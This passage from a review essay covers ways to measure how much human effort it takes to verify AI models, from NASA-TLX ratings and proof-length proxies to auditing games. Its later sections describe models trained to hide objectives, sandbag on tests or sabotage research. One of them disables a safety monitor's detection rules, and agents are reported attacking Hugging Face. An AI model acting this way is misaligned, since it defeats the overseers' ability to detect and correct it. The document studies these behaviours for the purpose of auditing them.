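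Participants' difficulty ratings mostly rose with the time they took. Lage and colleagues warn that pay may partly explain this, because people on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish sooner. People may also prefer something other than what helps them judge correctly. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the hidden assumptions in a plan, and others had to consider what would happen if one of its steps changed. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most and did not increase cognitive load, but users considered the "what if" questions more helpful.

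### Asking people how hard they worked

Time and accuracy can hide how hard someone is working. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) point out that a person may put in excessive effort to keep errors low when a task is demanding. An officer might keep up that effort for an hour but not for a week.

Researchers usually measure mental load by asking people to rate it. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100. A high score for performance means that the person thinks they did badly. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes how they developed the questionnaire from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental and manual tasks to aircraft simulation.

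In the original version, the person also says which scale mattered more in each of the 15 possible pairs. The number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight. Suppose an officer gives 80 for mental demand, 5 for physical demand, 40 for time pressure, 30 for performance, 70 for effort and 60 for frustration. The plain average is 47.5. If she chooses mental demand five times, effort four, frustration three, time pressure two, performance once and physical demand never, the weighted score is 64.7. Many researchers skip the weights because collecting them takes time and Kuo and colleagues consider the benefit unclear. A study therefore has to state which version it used.

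According to Kuo and colleagues, nearly 10 per cent of the papers at the 2024 CHI conference, a leading venue for research on how people use computers, used the questionnaire. They also cite many evaluations that support its reliability. But *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) reports other researchers' warning that a single total can hide the factors behind it. A check that frustrates people because of a badly designed screen can get the same total as one that is mentally hard, although only the first would be easy to fix. Taylor adds in *Tipping the Scales* that researchers draw the scales differently and round the answers inconsistently.

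A more basic objection to the arithmetic is that an average makes sense only if equal steps on the scale stand for equal differences in load. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* (Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey, 2023) examines the index's level of measurement, which determines what calculations its ratings can support. Suppose explanation A gets 20 for frustration and 80 for mental demand, while B gets 45 for both. B looks easier, with an average of 45 against 50. But if the load people rate as 45 is really closer to the one they rate as 80, and 60 would represent it better, then B's average is 60 and A looks easier, and the ratings alone can't show whether 45 or 60 is right.

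The answers can still be useful. If every officer rates A higher than B on all six scales, the order doesn't depend on the spacing. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* describes a view that concepts such as workload are tools for making predictions and don't reflect anything real. On that view, the bank should check whether officers who report a higher load later make more mistakes.

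### Reaction times and pupils

An experimenter can also measure mental load during a task by adding a second, very simple task. The more attention the main task takes, the more slowly people respond to the second. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 20 computer science students reading short Java programs. A small motor on each student's shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and they pressed a button as soon as they felt the vibration.

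Each student read six programs of about 30, 45 or 70 lines and could ask Google's Gemini chatbot for help with three of them. They then answered four questions about each program without the chatbot and rated how demanding the task had been. Because a few responses are always very slow, the researchers compared the logarithms of the times, which gives the difference as a percentage.

Students reacted 11.2 per cent more slowly when they had AI assistance. Their reactions were 12.7 per cent slower during reading and 6.9 per cent slower during the questions, when the chatbot was no longer available. The researchers left out periods when students were typing, which interferes with pressing the button. Scores were about the same, averaging 3.22 out of 4 with AI assistance and 3.23 without. About half of the attempts earned full marks, so the questions may have been too easy to show a benefit.

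The students did not report the extra load. Neither their NASA-TLX ratings nor their answers to a single difficulty question differed significantly between the two conditions. In written comments, many said their way of reading had not changed. Most used the AI for an overview and compared it with the code, at least when the program was complicated. About a quarter let the AI's explanation replace the code, and one of them wrote, "I then almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code." Another student complained that the AI's long explanations took more time to read and left out important information.

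White and colleagues conclude that developers do not accurately perceive how much mental effort AI tools take. The slower reactions are good evidence of extra load, but the evidence about what students felt is weaker. They gave their ratings after answering the questions, when nobody had AI assistance, so the ratings may partly reflect the questions. Twenty people may also be too few to detect a modest difference. Nobody knows how reaction time converts into effort, so reactions that are 11.2 per cent slower cannot be read as 11.2 per cent more effort. The researchers acknowledge that extra load may even be a good sign if it means that people are thinking more carefully.

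Another drawback, noted by Kuo and colleagues, is that the second task can add to the load. To learn how long a check normally takes, an experimenter should time some participants without the vibrating motor.

Pupils tend to widen when people think hard, and an eye tracker can record this without giving them anything extra to do. Bergh and Vassar measured the pupils of students who wrote three short programs, each harder than the last, with help from either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. They kept the lighting and screen brightness constant because pupils also respond to light, and they subtracted a baseline measured while each student did a simple copying exercise.

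The students rated the later programs as more difficult and requiring more effort, but their pupils were narrower than on the first program, by nearly a tenth of a millimetre in the ChatGPT group. The copying exercise used as a baseline was not restful, as half of the students rated it as at least as much effort as the first program. But the researchers subtracted the same baseline each time, so it can't explain why pupils narrowed from one program to the next. Perhaps the students were getting tired or more used to the laboratory. Only 44 of the 55 students in the analysis provided usable pupil data. Kuo and colleagues say that researchers disagree on which bodily signals are most reliable, and these results suggest that pupil size shouldn't be the only measure of load in a verification study.

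### Misjudging the time saved

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to trust people's own judgements of whether AI makes them faster. A bank might rely on such judgements because timing people is expensive, for example by asking its officers whether an AI assistant speeds up their checks. The study had 1,237 participants and used 24 small tasks, such as naming Olympic medalists or summarising an article. Some participants predicted how long each task would take with and without AI assistance. Others did the tasks, either with GPT-4o or without AI, while a hidden timer ran.

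People predicted their unassisted times well, with an average error of 2.5 seconds. They expected AI to save them more than a minute per task, but the tasks took almost a minute longer with AI than they had predicted. Overall, those who used AI were no faster than those who worked alone, although they saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. In the worst case, a logic puzzle, participants expected AI to save more than two minutes, but it added nearly two, largely because the chatbot's answers were long and hard to follow.

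Working with AI did feel easier, with average scores on a short version of the NASA-TLX 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake reduced effort for reduced time. Time and reported effort had a correlation of only 0.26, so neither is a good substitute for the other. Yu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which AI assistance slowed programmers by 19 per cent, although the programmers had expected it to make them faster.

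The figures might be different at a bank because the tasks took less than five minutes, the researchers did not control how motivated people were, and they analysed only acceptable answers. Newer models may also save more time than GPT-4o did. But the comparison between predicted and measured times is large and well designed, so the bank has good reason to time its officers instead of asking them how long their work takes.

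### How close these tasks are to checking a model

Narayanan and colleagues' verification task has the right form because a reader uses an explanation to reach a verdict that may be wrong. However, the task concerns a single recommendation, and participants did not have to judge whether the rules faithfully described the system.

The same materials could be used to study how people check a claim about every input, such as that no alien with a sore throat receives antibiotics. A reader checking one recommendation only has to find the rule that applies, but to check this claim she has to consider every rule that could lead to antibiotics, including combinations of conditions that she hasn't seen in any example. At 3.3 to 3.8 seconds per line, a list of 1,000 rules would take about an hour. This estimate is probably too low, because the per-line times come from the easier task and from lists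 of at most ten lines.

Counterfactual questions come closer to testing a property of the whole model than questions about single outputs do. If the bank's supplier claims that a customer's tone never affects what the model reveals, each counterfactual question tests one instance of that claim. Lage and colleagues found that people took longer and made more errors on counterfactual questions, which suggests that such claims may be harder to check than single outputs.

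The students in White and colleagues' study read material that determines what a program does on every input, as an officer does when she studies source code or a map of a network. But they answered comprehension questions rather than accepting or rejecting a claim. An experimenter could instead ask whether a program can ever print an account number, using a set of programs in which half can. The people in Ghosh and colleagues' study did have to decide whether AI output was ready to use, but they judged one plan and draft at a time rather than what the AI does on every input.

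The tasks in Bergh and Vassar and in Yu and colleagues are less like checking a model, because participants mostly had to produce something. Those studies help an experimenter choose what to measure, but they don't indicate how long a check of a model would take. None of the experiments lasted more than a couple of hours per person. For a check that lasts days, an experimenter would need to log working hours instead of using a stopwatch.

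## Estimating effort without human subjects

Timing people is too slow for some purposes. Even the smallest study of the bank's officers would take nearly 18 hours, which is reasonable for assessing one explanation. But if the supplier had a computer search through 10,000 candidate explanations, testing them all this way would take about 177,000 hours. A training process adjusts a network many thousands of times, so timing people at each adjustment isn't feasible. It needs a *proxy*, a quantity that a computer can calculate and that stands in for verification effort, such as the length of an explanation.

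For decades, software engineers have used proxies for human effort. Cyclomatic complexity, which dates from 1976, counts the independent paths through a program on the assumption that programs with more paths are harder to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that researchers have to validate such a measure with human subjects before using it to replace them.

### Counting the steps in a hand calculation

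In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested whether the number of operations a computer performs to run a model predicts how well people can run it by hand. They counted arithmetic operations and true-or-false tests. In a decision tree, each branch takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the value with a threshold. An answer five branches down takes 17 operations to reach, and one ten branches down takes 32.

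The researchers recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a yes or a no. The neural network does similar calculations in several rounds, using each round's results as inputs to the next. All the models classified invented data, so participants couldn't rely on knowledge of the subject.

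For the simulation question, participants calculated the model's output for a given input. For the two models that require sums, they filled in a form with a blank for every step. For the "what if" question, one input changed slightly and participants gave the new output. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so someone guessing would get each question right about 50 per cent of the time and both right about 25 per cent of the time.

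Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of 930 people who had solved a simple addition problem and said that they had done their best.

| Model | Simulation correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54 per cent score on "what if" questions about the neural network is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The other scores are better than chance, but they overstate how many people could do the calculation. If everyone who couldn't do it guessed, a score of 60 per cent would mean that only about one person in five could simulate the neural network, even with a form that led them through every step.

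People took longer as the number of operations rose. This is unsurprising for simulation, since the form made them carry out the operations one by one. Accuracy fell clearly with the operation count only for decision trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that they may have tested too narrow a range of counts for logistic regressions and neural networks. The counts for these two models also didn't overlap, so nobody can tell whether people did worse on neural networks because of the extra operations or something else about the models.

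The operation count is therefore a fair proxy for how long it takes to reproduce one output by hand, but a weaker proxy for accuracy. The compliance officer has a different task, which is to check the account-number claim. No officer would do this by repeating the model's operations, since a language model with ten billion parameters performs roughly 20 billion of them for each word fragment it produces.

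### Testing a proxy against people

To test a proxy, an experimenter can choose explanations with a wide range of proxy values, have people use them to reach verdicts, and record the time and both error rates. The experimenter then fits a formula to some of the results and uses it to predict the rest, including results for readers and explanations not used in the fitting. If the proxy predicts no better than a word count, there is no reason to use it.

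The experimenter should measure the correlation between the proxy and checking time separately for each type of explanation. Suppose diagrams have low proxy values and take about two minutes to check, while written arguments have high values and take about ten. The proxy will then correlate strongly with time across the whole collection, even if it doesn't correlate with time among the diagrams. In that case, a supplier who used it to choose among diagrams would do no better than by choosing at random.

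A proxy that works for one dataset may also fail for another. Slack and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lage and others included user studies when choosing a decision tree. This process ended up minimising the number of branching points for some datasets and the average path length for others.

The most serious problem arises when a computer searches for the explanation with the best proxy value. Suppose that candidate explanations take officers 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of four minutes, and that the proxy predicts each time with an independent error that has the same standard deviation. The correlation between predicted and real times is then about 0.7, which most researchers would consider good. But if the computer picks the best of 1,000 candidates and both the times and the errors are normally distributed, the predicted time will average less than two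 minutes, while officers will actually need nearly 11. The search still finds a better explanation than average, but it favours candidates whose times the proxy underestimates, so researchers have to time people again on the chosen explanation.

The new test has to include false claims, because a search that optimizes only for brevity may remove the details that would have exposed a leak. A proxy used to choose between explanations only has to rank them correctly, but one used for staffing also has to predict how many minutes verification takes.

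### Turning an understanding of a network into a proof

Gross and colleagues measure how well someone understands a network by how short a proof the understanding makes possible. They followed these steps with the tiny transformers that pick the largest of four numbers:

1. They studied one trained network. Raising a number by 1 made the network pay it about 3.4 times as much attention, and the network then copied the number that received the most attention. They confirmed that the other 150 networks worked in the same way.
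2. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and calculates a minimum accuracy for it, using this understanding to avoid trying every input.
3. They proved on paper that the program's answer never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever weights it receives.
4. They ran the program on every network. The paper argument and the record of the program's calculations together form the proof for that network.

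They estimate the length of a proof from the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The tightness of the bound is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

The third step prevents cheating. In related work, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a program that accepted the explanation without checking it would also accept a false claim of perfect accuracy. The paper's program has to give a valid minimum for accuracy even when the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can only weaken the guarantee.

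The proof of 95.31 per cent accuracy shows how understanding a model can reduce the work of verifying it. To cover the sequence 50, 12, 31, 20, the program tests simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers but only one other value, such as 50, 12, 12, 20 and 50, 31, 31, 20. Gross and colleagues prove that if a network of this type gets all the simpler sequences right, it also gets the original right. The order of the numbers hardly affects these networks, so the program assumes the worst order instead of testing each one. This leaves at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of three values, compared with 16.8 million full sequences.

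Trying inputs one by one with the same amount of computing would cover only about four of the 16.8 million sequences, so the accuracy it could guarantee would be almost zero.

The proof of 70.2 per cent accuracy is shorter still, because the program also groups numbers that are well below the largest and uses the worst case for each group. This can greatly reduce the accuracy it can guarantee. Suppose a network's score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number. When that number is small, the parts are 0 and 10, and when it is large, they are 10 and 0. The sum is always 10, but a program that finds the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average effect of the shared number into one of the parts before finding the minimum. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

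The researchers tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs consistently gave looser bounds. Shorter proofs also relied on more understanding, which the researchers measured by counting how many numbers they would still need to describe a network's behaviour if the explanation were correct. The count was about a billion for trying every input, 16,000 for the proof with a bound of 95.31 per cent and 8,000 for the proof with a bound of 70.2 per cent. Among proofs of similar length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that more closely matched the simple description of attention. This supports using tightness as a measure of faithfulness, at least for these networks.

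### Small errors that add up

No explanation accounts for every weight in a network. The unexplained remainder may do almost nothing in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst it could do. If 100 unexplained effects each raise or lower a score by 1 at random, they will typically change it by about 10 in total. A proof has to allow for a change of 100 unless someone can show that the effects don't all push the score in the same direction.

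The gap grows when one calculation feeds into another. In the tiny transformers, the attention pattern comes from multiplying several tables of weights. A simple description of the product has only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately and assumed the resulting errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. If each layer of a 30-layer network could double the error it receives, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to about a million.

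In Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross distinguishes two sources of this noise. Some of it serves no purpose, and further training might suppress it. The rest comes from parts of the network that are useful for other things, so engineers can't simply remove it. They may be able to show that two such parts barely interfere, but with 10,000 parts there are about 50 million pairs to check. Gross says he has found no fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger networks, although he now sees proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations.

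Wu and colleagues later studied networks that take two rearrangements of five objects and compute the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier groups had explained such networks in conflicting ways, and neither explanation led to a useful guarantee of accuracy. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both groups had overlooked. Their verification program runs three times as fast as trying every input and guarantees at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. The guarantee is weaker for the remaining networks, possibly because the explanation is incomplete or because the worst-case assumptions are too pessimistic.

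*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face. Earlier researchers had described what the middle layer of such a network computes, but not how. The paper explains the calculation as a form of numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up thin slices, and supports this explanation with a formal proof.

In all these cases, researchers had to devise a proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, which learns to describe the activity in many layers of a network with one shared list of features. The proof treats the features as if they acted separately and adds an error term for their interactions. For a whole model, the errors are still so large that the guarantee provides no information.

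The error term is also useful because a computer can calculate it during training. The researchers penalised a crosscoder for interactions while it learned to describe a small language model that writes children's stories. Without the penalty, the strongest feature accounted for about 30 per cent of the total strength of the features acting on each artificial neuron. The penalty raised this share to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. Stronger penalties raised it further but made the description less accurate. The penalty measures interactions rather than people's understanding, though fewer interactions may well make a network easier for people to understand.

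### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the work on compact proofs but thinks that proofs will never be practical for large networks. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that it is very hard to prove the *absence* of structure. For example, nobody has proved that one in ten digits of π is a zero, but this is a sensible estimate because the digits show no pattern. ARC wants to treat the unexplained parts of a network in the same way. A *heuristic explanation* gives a best estimate that assumes there is no further structure, and the estimate may have to change if someone points some out. For the networks that pick the largest number, such an explanation estimated the accuracy much more closely than the proofs did, but without a guarantee.

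ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The total surprise is the explanation's length in bits plus the surprise that remains once someone has it.

In ARC's example, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads.

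Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying the gate takes one bit, because it could have been an AND gate. Each "true" is now less surprising, at about 0.415 bits (log₂(1/0.75)), so all 256 take 106.25 bits. The total falls to 107.25 bits.

The circuit also has a top half and a bottom half, whose NOT gates follow a matching pattern. Describing this pattern takes 15 more bits, and on its own it removes only slightly more than 15 bits of surprise. Each AND gate in one half also corresponds to an OR gate in the other, which takes another seven bits to describe. Together, these patterns make the bottom half the exact opposite of the top half, so one of them must always be true and no surprise remains.

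| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Surprise remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The two parts of the total correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but they are in the same unit, so a computer can minimise their sum. The method also covers networks that have memorised facts, for which a list of the facts is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total.

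### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

In 2025, ARC adopted the more specific goal of estimating a network's average behaviour more efficiently than by running it on random inputs (*Competing with sampling*). The main application is to rare failures. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No test run in 2025 on ordinary inputs would reveal this failure.

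Suppose the bank's model leaks an account number only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails once in a million conversations. If the failures are independent, the chance of a leak is one in 10^18, so an officer would need about 10^18 random conversations to see one. But an officer who knows about the three safeguards can estimate each failure rate separately and multiply the rates, which takes about three million conversations in total.

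This estimate assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If one cleverly worded message disables all three, a leak could happen once in a million conversations, a trillion times as often as estimated. The explanation therefore has to be right about how the safeguards are related, and three million conversations would probably contain too few failures to show that the assumption was wrong.

ARC calls its minimum requirement the *matching sampling principle*. It proposes that, for every type of network, there is an estimating program that, given a suitable explanation, takes no longer than random sampling and has no larger an average squared error. The explanation can be at most roughly as long as the list of the network's weights. ARC expects a program that matches sampling on every network to do much better on trained networks, because these have a lot of structure to exploit.

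The program also has to deduce its estimate from the structure of the network. If it tries 100 inputs and gets "yes" every time, it may not assume that other inputs would give the same result. An explanation could meet the time and accuracy requirements by stating the right answer, so ARC requires the program to answer questions about the network chosen at random from a set too large for the explanation to list every answer.

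Small average errors can be misleading when failures are rare. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that always guessing zero gives a very small absolute error. If the true rate is one in 10^18, sampling needs about 10^18 conversations to match the average squared error of always guessing zero. An estimator of leaks therefore has to be accurate relative to the true rate.

ARC reports success with some mathematical problems and with networks that have random weights, and partial progress with two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. Hilton presented tests of estimation methods on small language models with one to four layers. ARC has announced a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The methods are still far from working on the bank's model. ARC says they lack, among other things, a way to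 handle real inputs, such as the messages ChatGPT receives.

### Where the proxies part from human effort

A supplier can use these measures to see how much work a computer has to do, but a person's work may change in the opposite direction. Anyone can understand a proof that tries all 16.8 million sequences, because the argument takes one sentence. The proof of 95.31 per cent needs far less computing, but a reader has to follow an argument for why simpler sequences are enough. The proof of 70.2 per cent is even shorter and adds more mathematical devices for the reader to check.

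A person has to read the program, the statement of what it guarantees, and the paper argument, but nobody would read the calculations. Gross says in Filan's interview that the paper argument could go into a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical reasoning step by step. An officer would then have much less to read, but she would still have to decide whether the stated guarantee is the one the bank needs. Gross also explains that a "compact" proof is quick to check but not necessarily easy to find, so a proof's length doesn't measure the time researchers spend studying the network.

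Length also doesn't reflect what the reader already knows. A supplier might write that its filter blocks any number that passes the check-digit test for payment cards. An officer who knows the test can read this in seconds, while one who doesn't has to learn it first. Similarly, someone who knows the rules for negating AND and OR gates can see the 23 bits of ARC's best explanation as one fact, that the bottom half is the opposite of the top. Newly invented terms make a text harder to read than its length suggests. In the timing experiments with aliens, each new concept slowed people down more than an extra line did.

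*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a test of whether an explanation is accurate and simple. "Simple" here means that a computer can check the resulting proof efficiently. A supplier who advertises an explanation as simple on this basis has therefore not shown that an officer could use it.

ARC no longer aims for humans to understand its explanations. It expects that they may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, and that only a program will read them. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* sees this as an advantage, because the quality of an explanation would no longer depend on who reads it. But ARC doesn't require the estimating program to check that the explanation is true. It argues that this is acceptable when the explanation comes from a procedure that followed the network's training, since the accuracy guarantee would cover that procedure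 too. The bank's officer would then have to find out whether the supplier had really used the procedure, and she couldn't work out how many hours that takes from the length of the explanation or the running time of the program.

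## Counting person-hours in audits of language models

Auditing a whole language model can take experts hours to weeks, so researchers count the work in person-hours instead of seconds. They often test whether auditors reach the right verdict by running an *auditing game*, in which a red team trains a model to have a particular flaw and a blue team has to find the flaw without knowing what it is.

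Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. The model acquired the hidden objective of exploiting those biases, and the researchers also trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found it.

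Good access probably made the task easier. When Anthropic later had AI agents replay the game, the agents did best with tools for inspecting the model's internal activity and for searching its training data by meaning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was not surprised that the auditors succeeded. It wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that people with access to the training data should be able to catch a behaviour so broad, common and easily triggered. A bank whose supplier gives it only a chat window would need more hours and might never find the objective.

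### Two hours or 240

The teams in that game had no harmless models to examine, so their rate of false accusations is unknown. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included some. A blue team of three or four people received five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed their true capabilities during tests. The team had 160 person-hours to decide which ones did so. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three harmless ones. They then had another 80 person-hours, this time with permission to train the models, and finished with two correct verdicts out of five, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

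The team ran out of time before trying its best method, a short round of training, on one of the harmless models and on the task where the second sandbagging model was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would probably have corrected both verdicts, bringing the total to four correct out of five. They warn that this later finding is weak evidence because everyone knew the answers by then.

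An audit at Anthropic took much less time. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and prepared two harmless versions. An automated agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. One researcher then had two hours to judge all five models and classified them all correctly.

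The time limit in the sandbagging game was 120 times as long for the same number of models, and the result was worse. Most of the difference probably comes from how well the flaws were hidden. The red team in the sandbagging game tried to defeat the auditors, whereas Treutlein and colleagues did not train their models to conceal the sabotage. In one transcript, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor switched off all the monitor's detection rules. The auditor also did similar work in Anthropic's real audits. A two-hour budget would therefore be reasonable only for an experienced auditor looking for a flaw that the model does not try to hide.

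Neither game shows how much each extra hour improves the verdict. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) recorded auditors' opinions every half hour, but the auditors were examining records of research projects, not models. A researcher had sabotaged about half the projects. With help from AI tools, 25 people looked for sabotage in 104 audits of 90 minutes each.

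Success was measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen sabotaged project gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. The auditors reached 0.51 after 30 minutes, 0.56 after 60 and 0.59 after 90, but the sample is too small to be sure that they improved. If they had rejected every project they thought at least 54 per cent likely to be sabotaged, they would have accepted 49 per cent of the sabotaged projects and rejected 31 per cent of the honest ones. These error rates add up to 80 per cent, not far below the 100 per cent that a verifier would get by ignoring the evidence. In a similar test by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, people had two hours to audit research code and reached 0.68. They said two hours was not a lot of time.

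Adding auditors helped less than the individual results suggest. The sabotaged projects contained 33 separate flaws, and auditors fully identified the flaws they encountered only 17 per cent of the time. Each project had between three and six auditors. If they had missed flaws independently, and all the flaws had been equally hard to find, together they would have fully identified nearly 60 per cent of them. They actually identified 42 per cent, and no auditor found any part of 16 of the flaws.

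### Letting AI agents do the searching

Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic also says that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible. Its AI agents could replay the game by Marks and colleagues from scratch any number of times. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of runs, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42 per cent.

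Sheshadri and colleagues have since built a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigates a model until it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then makes ten guesses about the behaviour. When the agent could only converse with the model, one of its ten guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which uses a second language model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent.

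These searches take almost no human time, but the guesses still need checking. In the experiment, a program compared them with the planted behaviour. In a real audit nobody knows the behaviour beforehand, so a person would have to investigate all ten guesses. At an hour each, that would take ten hours per run, and the person would often find nothing. Another of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

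The agent in the two-hour audit couldn't have replaced the researcher either. Its overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Some newer models may be better auditors than people. On the sabotaged research projects, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the human auditors, even though only the humans could run experiments. Shenoy and colleagues caution that the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic says its agents sometimes failed in ways people wouldn't, such as by losing track of a long investigation. An agent's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how many hours a human auditor would need.

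Agents may also use much less effort than they are allowed. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looking for planted biases could take up to 15 turns but used 3.4 on average. It spent the most turns on the bias it was worst at finding, presumably because that bias was harder to detect, so this result doesn't show that working longer makes an auditor worse.

### Outside reviews of a developer's claims

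In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe. The official review began on 20 August, and METR published it on 28 October, nearly ten weeks later. METR does not give the total hours spent. Over that period, one person working half a day a week would have spent about 40 hours, and three people working full time about 1,200.

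METR's reviewers read an unredacted version of the report, asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, requested more detail on five subjects and interviewed one employee. One of their questions led to a correction. Anthropic had first told them that training put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its motives. When the reviewers asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A full count of the effort would also include the time Anthropic's staff spent on the review.

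In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. That is about 120 hours at 40 hours a week, not counting time spent by Anthropic employees who answered questions. The attacks revealed several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) separately reviewed two versions of that report, dated three weeks apart. Reviewers have to repeat some of their work whenever a developer revises its claims.

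METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work by three people at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. If all three worked eight hours a day, they spent 144 hours. That would allow less than seven minutes for each of about 1,300 transcripts, which were extremely long. So they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", and used about $400,000 of computing. Another team with the same 144 hours and a small computing budget could not have done the same investigation.

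### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

A successful auditing game shows that auditors can find a particular kind of flaw, but a bank that is about to rely on a model needs to know how likely it is that a flaw remains after auditors have found nothing. Suppose, hypothetically, that one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and that auditors find 75 per cent of planted flaws and never report a flaw in a sound model. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, an audit that finds nothing reduces the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent. If auditors find only 10 per cent of real flaws, the chance falls only to 9.1 per cent. The bank can't determine from the game which figure applies, because the game measures only how often auditors find planted flaws.

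Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the training used to plant a behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of the network, while an accidental flaw may be more diffuse. The difficulty also depends on how the flaw is planted. Their agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. However, Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a red team that tries hard to hide a flaw may make it harder to find than an accidental one. METR was uncertain about rarer or more sophisticated misbehaviour, and thought that Anthropic's auditing games revealed little about it.

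Auditors who find one serious flaw can still miss others. In one of the sabotaged research projects, four of five auditors fully identified one serious flaw and the fifth identified part of it, but none of them found the other two.

False alarms also create more work for each real flaw found when flaws are rare. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1 per cent of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6 per cent of the projects their auditors flagged would be sabotaged. An organisation would have to investigate around 60 flagged projects to find each sabotaged one.

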